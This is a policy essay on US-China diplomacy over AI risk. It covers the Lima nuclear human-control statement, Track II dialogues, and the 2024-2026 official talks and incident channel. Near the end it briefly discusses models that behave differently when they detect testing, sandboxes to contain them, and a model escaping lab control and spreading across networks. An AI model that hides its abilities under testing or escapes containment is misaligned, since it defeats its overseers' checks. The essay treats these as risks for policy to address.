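The Lima rule covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. An AI system could read satellite data and report incoming missiles, and a second system could rank the possible responses. If a president with a few minutes to choose accepted the top-ranked option, the rule would be satisfied because a human made the decision, even if the warning was false and the president had no way to check it.

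Qi makes a similar point in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. He argues that the difficulty with AI in nuclear strategy goes beyond "controlling the button," because militaries embed AI at many points in systems that combine people and machines. Biased algorithms, bad training data or deepfakes could mislead leaders who remain formally in charge. He adds that even if humans make the decisions, a weaker country may fear losing its hidden nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first if AI helps the other side find them.

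The American glossary sets a higher standard than the presidents did. Under its definition of meaningful human control, operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an action is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested system. The president in the example might not meet that standard. But the Lima wording omits the word "meaningful," and neither government's account defines "human control."

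The presidents also did not announce any way to check compliance. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but cannot count algorithms or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) see less need to verify compliance with the Lima statement. They argue that each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. This makes cheating less likely, but it also means the statement may have changed very little about how either country runs its nuclear forces.

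A stronger rule would have to cover the systems themselves. Sun Chenghao of CISS, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that some uses may be beneficial. He would break nuclear operations into separate steps, identify the risks at each one and look for red lines that both countries could accept. That requires each side to reveal something about its most secret systems, and Sun does not expect much openness soon. He also suggests extending the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and using Track II talks to begin working out which ones.

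### Doubts about Track II

Hass said on Brookings' Geneva podcast that he had heard skepticism about Track II talks both in government and since leaving it, and he asked Edelman to answer it. Edelman conceded that outsiders have no authority and can never claim better access than officials, but said they have time that officials lack. Officials cannot spend a hundred hours in discussion or write a 50-page study of every issue, he said, so they rely on experts to find options they might have missed.

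Edelman values the deniability of such talks, but it is less convincing when the two teams are not equally independent. American participants can publicly attack their government's policy at little risk. Their Chinese counterparts work in a one-party state, some at institutions that serve it, and a few will not give their names. A skeptic can reasonably suspect that they bring approved positions and take home what they learn about American thinking. Some of their published work follows Beijing's line. In an essay in the June collection, for example, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no comparable demand of Beijing.

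The suspicion does not fit everything they have done. Xiao spoke openly in January 2025 about the dispute over AGI among Chinese experts, and in September 2026 she wrote that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda for the official AI talks. Ties to the state are also useful, because a Chinese scholar without them could not carry an idea to officials. But those ties mean that Americans cannot treat the Chinese team's acceptance of a principle as the verdict of independent experts, though it is still valuable as a sign that Beijing may tolerate the principle. Edelman's broader answer is that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and does not need trust.

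Another doubt concerns the results. Zheng Lefeng, a member of the Tsinghua team who replied to Chan in the essays on non-state actors, called the Lima consensus "largely symbolic," though he thought it showed that rivals could still agree about unacceptable risks. Hass defends the dialogue by saying that progress is "very jagged," and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly becomes much more productive. Seven years of experience support this description, and it is a sensible reason not to give up after one bad round. But supporters could also use it to excuse almost any run of failures, since they can always say that progress will soon pick up.

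Xiao said in January 2025 that new sanctions had made the dialogue harder and that tension between the countries had limited its progress. In September 2026 she wrote that the main obstacles to official progress on AI were political more than technical. If she is right, further agreement among experts will not remove those obstacles, and patience may not either. She also advises avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks, the kind of restraint that worries critics such as Pottinger and Gallagher.

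## How Hass would run official AI talks, and how the real ones went

Politics may be the main obstacle to official talks, as Xiao argues, but Hass stresses poor preparation, which governments can fix more easily. He began giving advice on this soon after Biden and Xi met at Woodside on November 15, 2023, and agreed to open government talks on AI. The two sides described that agreement differently from the start. The White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through the talks. Xinhua reported only that a dialogue on AI was one area where the two governments would cooperate more, without stating its purpose.

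### What Hass wanted on the agenda

Hass and Webster compared the two accounts in their January 2024 Brookings roadmap. They thought the problem went beyond wording, because people in US-China meetings used "AI" to mean everything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to a robot apocalypse. They advised officials to choose specific problems that both governments could make progress on. Otherwise, the talks might become another forum for "ritual airing of grievances."

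They listed military uses first, though they considered the subject arguably the hardest. Besides the rule on nuclear launches, they wanted the two countries to develop common expectations about how rigorously a military should test an AI system before using it in the field.

They also proposed work on sharing data. Climate and disease researchers could learn more from combined American and Chinese data, but both governments see security risks in giving a rival satellite readings or human genomes. Some techniques let a developer train a model on data without seeing the sensitive details, but they help only if both governments trust them. Hass and Webster therefore wanted experts to write standards that both governments would vet, beginning in a few fields where security worries were blocking useful work.

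They also proposed that expert teams make the two countries' systems for labeling or watermarking AI-generated text, images and video as compatible as possible. Both governments already wanted such labels, but a labeling system has limited value if only one country adopts it.

Hass and Webster would have kept two subjects out of the talks. One was American export controls on chips, which the Biden administration was not going to negotiate away. The other was China's use of AI for domestic surveillance, because condemning it, "however justified," would achieve nothing. Each side would give up a complaint it badly wanted to make. The trade is not quite even, because chip controls would keep limiting Chinese developers during the talks, while Chinese surveillance does not limit American ones.

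In their April 2024 Brookings essay, Hass and Kahl also raised dangers that both countries face. AI could help attackers disable hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids or air traffic control, or help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. These dangers are easier to discuss than weapons when the attacker is a criminal or terrorist group, because both governments can cooperate without giving up a military advantage. They are much harder to discuss if one government suspects the other of the attack.

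### What a crisis channel would have to do

Hass and Kahl also asked, but did not answer, how the two governments should clarify their intentions when a deepfake from one country starts circulating in the other. A hypothetical case shows how much an answer would involve. Two days before an American election, a fake video shows a candidate taking a bribe, and American analysts trace the earliest copies to accounts in China.

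Washington needs to know where the video came from and whether the Chinese government was behind it. The trace helps only with the origin, because the video could have been posted by a state agency, a hobbyist, a criminal or a third country using Chinese servers. A watermark would help only if the video's maker used a tool that adds one and left it in place.

An American official therefore contacts Beijing. Whoever answers must be able to get information from China's security services within hours. A denial alone would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Beijing would be more convincing if it shut down the accounts, handed over their registration records or publicly called the video a fake. Washington must decide how much evidence to share, since explaining how it traced the video could teach Beijing how to hide the origin of the next one.

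The two governments could settle very little of this during the crisis. They would need to agree beforehand on who answers, what kind of incident justifies a call, how quickly a reply is due and what it should contain. They would also need some shared idea of which information operations are out of bounds, another question Hass and Kahl raised. Without that shared idea, Beijing could admit to making the video and still insist it had broken no rule.

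### Geneva, May 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI development. The two sides announced no agreement, and both had aired the kind of grievances that Hass and Webster had warned about four months earlier.

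On the Brookings podcast from Geneva in July 2026, Hass called the Biden administration's attempt at official AI talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared." He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve, and he recommended aligning those expectations before talks begin.

Hass did not take part in the meeting, having left government seven years earlier. The two delegations' public statements fit his diagnosis, but they do not show that better preparation would have produced a better meeting. Officials can prepare thoroughly and still want different things. Sullivan says Chinese distrust made the nuclear rule hard to negotiate, and that distrust could have spoiled a well-prepared meeting too.

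The two governments held no second round under Biden. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. Hass's diagnosis may explain why neither side was eager to return, and the change of administration in January 2025 and that year's tariff fight probably made another round less likely. But if the newsletter is right that the Geneva meeting led to the Lima statement, "shambolic" may describe the meeting well but understate its results.

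### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump assigned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his team to prepare the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Six weeks before the summit, in Brookings' *The Current* (2026), Hass called the lack of sustained strategic dialogue "somewhat extraordinary" at a time of several wars. Treasury officials later said that the leaders would discuss AI, particularly threats from non-state actors.

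In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass interviewed his colleague Kyle Chan about this plan before the summit. The proposals in the interview are Chan's. He again called for nonbinding common safety guidelines and for shared information about misuse. He also wanted formal and informal emergency channels so that during an attack each side could share information and work out who was responsible.

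In Beijing the two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's announcement did not specify their scope. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* says discussions of safety protocols seemed to have begun but had produced no agreement. Chinese experts wanted a broader agenda. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems and red lines in nuclear command, and Sun Chenghao added AI's effects on employment, according to aisafetychina.

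Hass responded to this agreement on the Brookings podcast in July. He reasoned that Trump and Xi, who knew they would meet again in September, would not have raised expectations about AI unless they wanted some progress by then. He thought the most pressing subjects were AI's power to amplify cyberattacks and the threat to critical infrastructure, much as he and Kahl had written in 2024. Edelman added biological terrorism but was unsure the two leaders could discuss anything so sensitive.

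Bessent had said talks could start within four to eight weeks. The first reported exchange came after about 18 weeks, on September 20, when he and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting about trade and says in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the administration's new name for all AI. The dialogue would next meet by November, and the two governments would also set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. The two sides' accounts matched far better than those from Woodside. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)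 described the same dialogue, month and channel, but kept to "artificial intelligence," although the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence."

As Berkowitz points out, the agreement left unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each government would have to tell the other. The deepfake case shows that the governments would need to settle these questions, among others, in advance.

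Analysts disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Those cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that both governments and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action" at the summit, which he thought might be remembered as a fatal blunder.

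### Shenzhen and the November round

Chinese negotiators knew that the September agreement was thin. A person close to the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the November round would take up specifics. Wallstreetcn reprinted the account's article in early October as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed that the two governments agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. It also proposed that they settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It called for more countries to have a voice as well.

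On November 10, Bessent described the American aims in a speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the coming Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Both agendas covered incidents, but Bessent stressed testing, while the Chinese article put definitions and reporting duties first.

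Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails," and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes well beyond the Lima rule, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not define "major" or "involved."

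It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), so the governments may have treated talks around the summit as the round. But Bessent mentioned no such session in his remarks afterwards, as AsiaOne reported them. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. No delegation list, joint text or agreed procedure for the incident channel had become public by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

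### How the 2026 talks compare with Hass's advice

Preparation improved, but it often came after the announcements. The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May before their governments had publicly settled its scope, and in September they agreed to a channel before saying what it was for. By November each side had at least made its priorities known, and these priorities had more in common than the complaints exchanged in Geneva. There is less evidence that officials combined them into one agenda. Vice Premier He, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke on November 6 to follow up on the earlier summits, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions only economic matters.

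The scope was closer to what Hass had recommended. The plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors fits the dangers he and Kahl identified, and the incident channel could be the kind of early win he and Webster wanted. Military AI came up only at the end, in Bessent's loosely worded account. Neither government's announcements included data sharing or labels.

The talks departed most from Hass and Webster's design in their staffing. Hass and Webster put military uses first, but the officials in charge were economic negotiators who cannot speak for either country's armed forces. These officials also handle tariffs and argue over technology restrictions, so the chip dispute that Hass and Webster wanted to keep out of the talks could easily come up. According to CBS News, the governments agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, which partly makes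 up for the negotiators' lack of military authority.

There is still a good case for using Bessent and He, because their channel was the one that worked and both had their presidents' backing. At a Brookings event in October, Chan said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China," even if the dialogue was limited at first. A team of AI and defense specialists would suit Hass's agenda better, but only if Beijing sent people with enough authority to answer them.

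### Objections to official talks, and narrower alternatives

One objection is that AI talks reward Beijing whatever they achieve. In the interview with Hass, Chan expected Xi to use the May summit to present China as a leader in governing AI, and to seek a limit on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI companies. If Washington delayed new controls to protect the talks, China would gain something concrete just for talking. But in November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The November restrictions are only one case, but they are direct evidence that talking about AI did not stop Washington from acting. China did gain prestige from the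 summits, which is harder to weigh.

Verification is a more serious problem for any ambitious agreement. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, contributed to *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), which predicted little agreement before the September summit. At the October event, someone asked Lewis whether arms control was a suitable model for AI. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

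This objection does not apply to most of Hass's agenda. Compatible watermarks and a working crisis line do not require inspectors, since each government can see whether a watermark is readable or whether anyone answers a call. But neither government could readily check whether the other was keeping a promise to test military AI thoroughly or to keep a human involved in every major operation, and the temptation to break such a promise would be greatest in a war.

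Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted to begin with technical exchanges. He suggested comparing ways to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and ways to test models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. He also asked how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run tests, that would contain such models. This approach largely avoids the verification problem, because a laboratory that receives a testing method can check whether it works on its own models. But explaining how to find a dangerous ability may reveal something about one's own systems.

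Shared guidelines also raise a dispute over who writes them. Chan wants the United States to take a central role and keep China from setting the terms alone. Cai, as quoted by aisafetychina, says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks Washington had defined. Nonbinding wording makes this dispute easier to negotiate but does not resolve it.

The incident channel involves a similar choice between strict rules and an informal start. Yuyuan Tantian's article favors deadlines and consequences for failing to report. Chan proposes "selective sharing," in which the two sides would begin with limited information and discussion of incidents that are already public, then share more over time. A government has good reasons to keep quiet if one of its laboratories loses control of a model, because a report would expose both a security failure and what the model can do. A deadline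 would add pressure to report, but neither side could be sure the other had reported everything. Chan's approach is easier to begin and closer to the early wins that Hass and Webster wanted. It would still leave officials improvising in an emergency unless the two governments also agreed on a short list of incidents that always require a call, such as a model spreading across the other country's networks.
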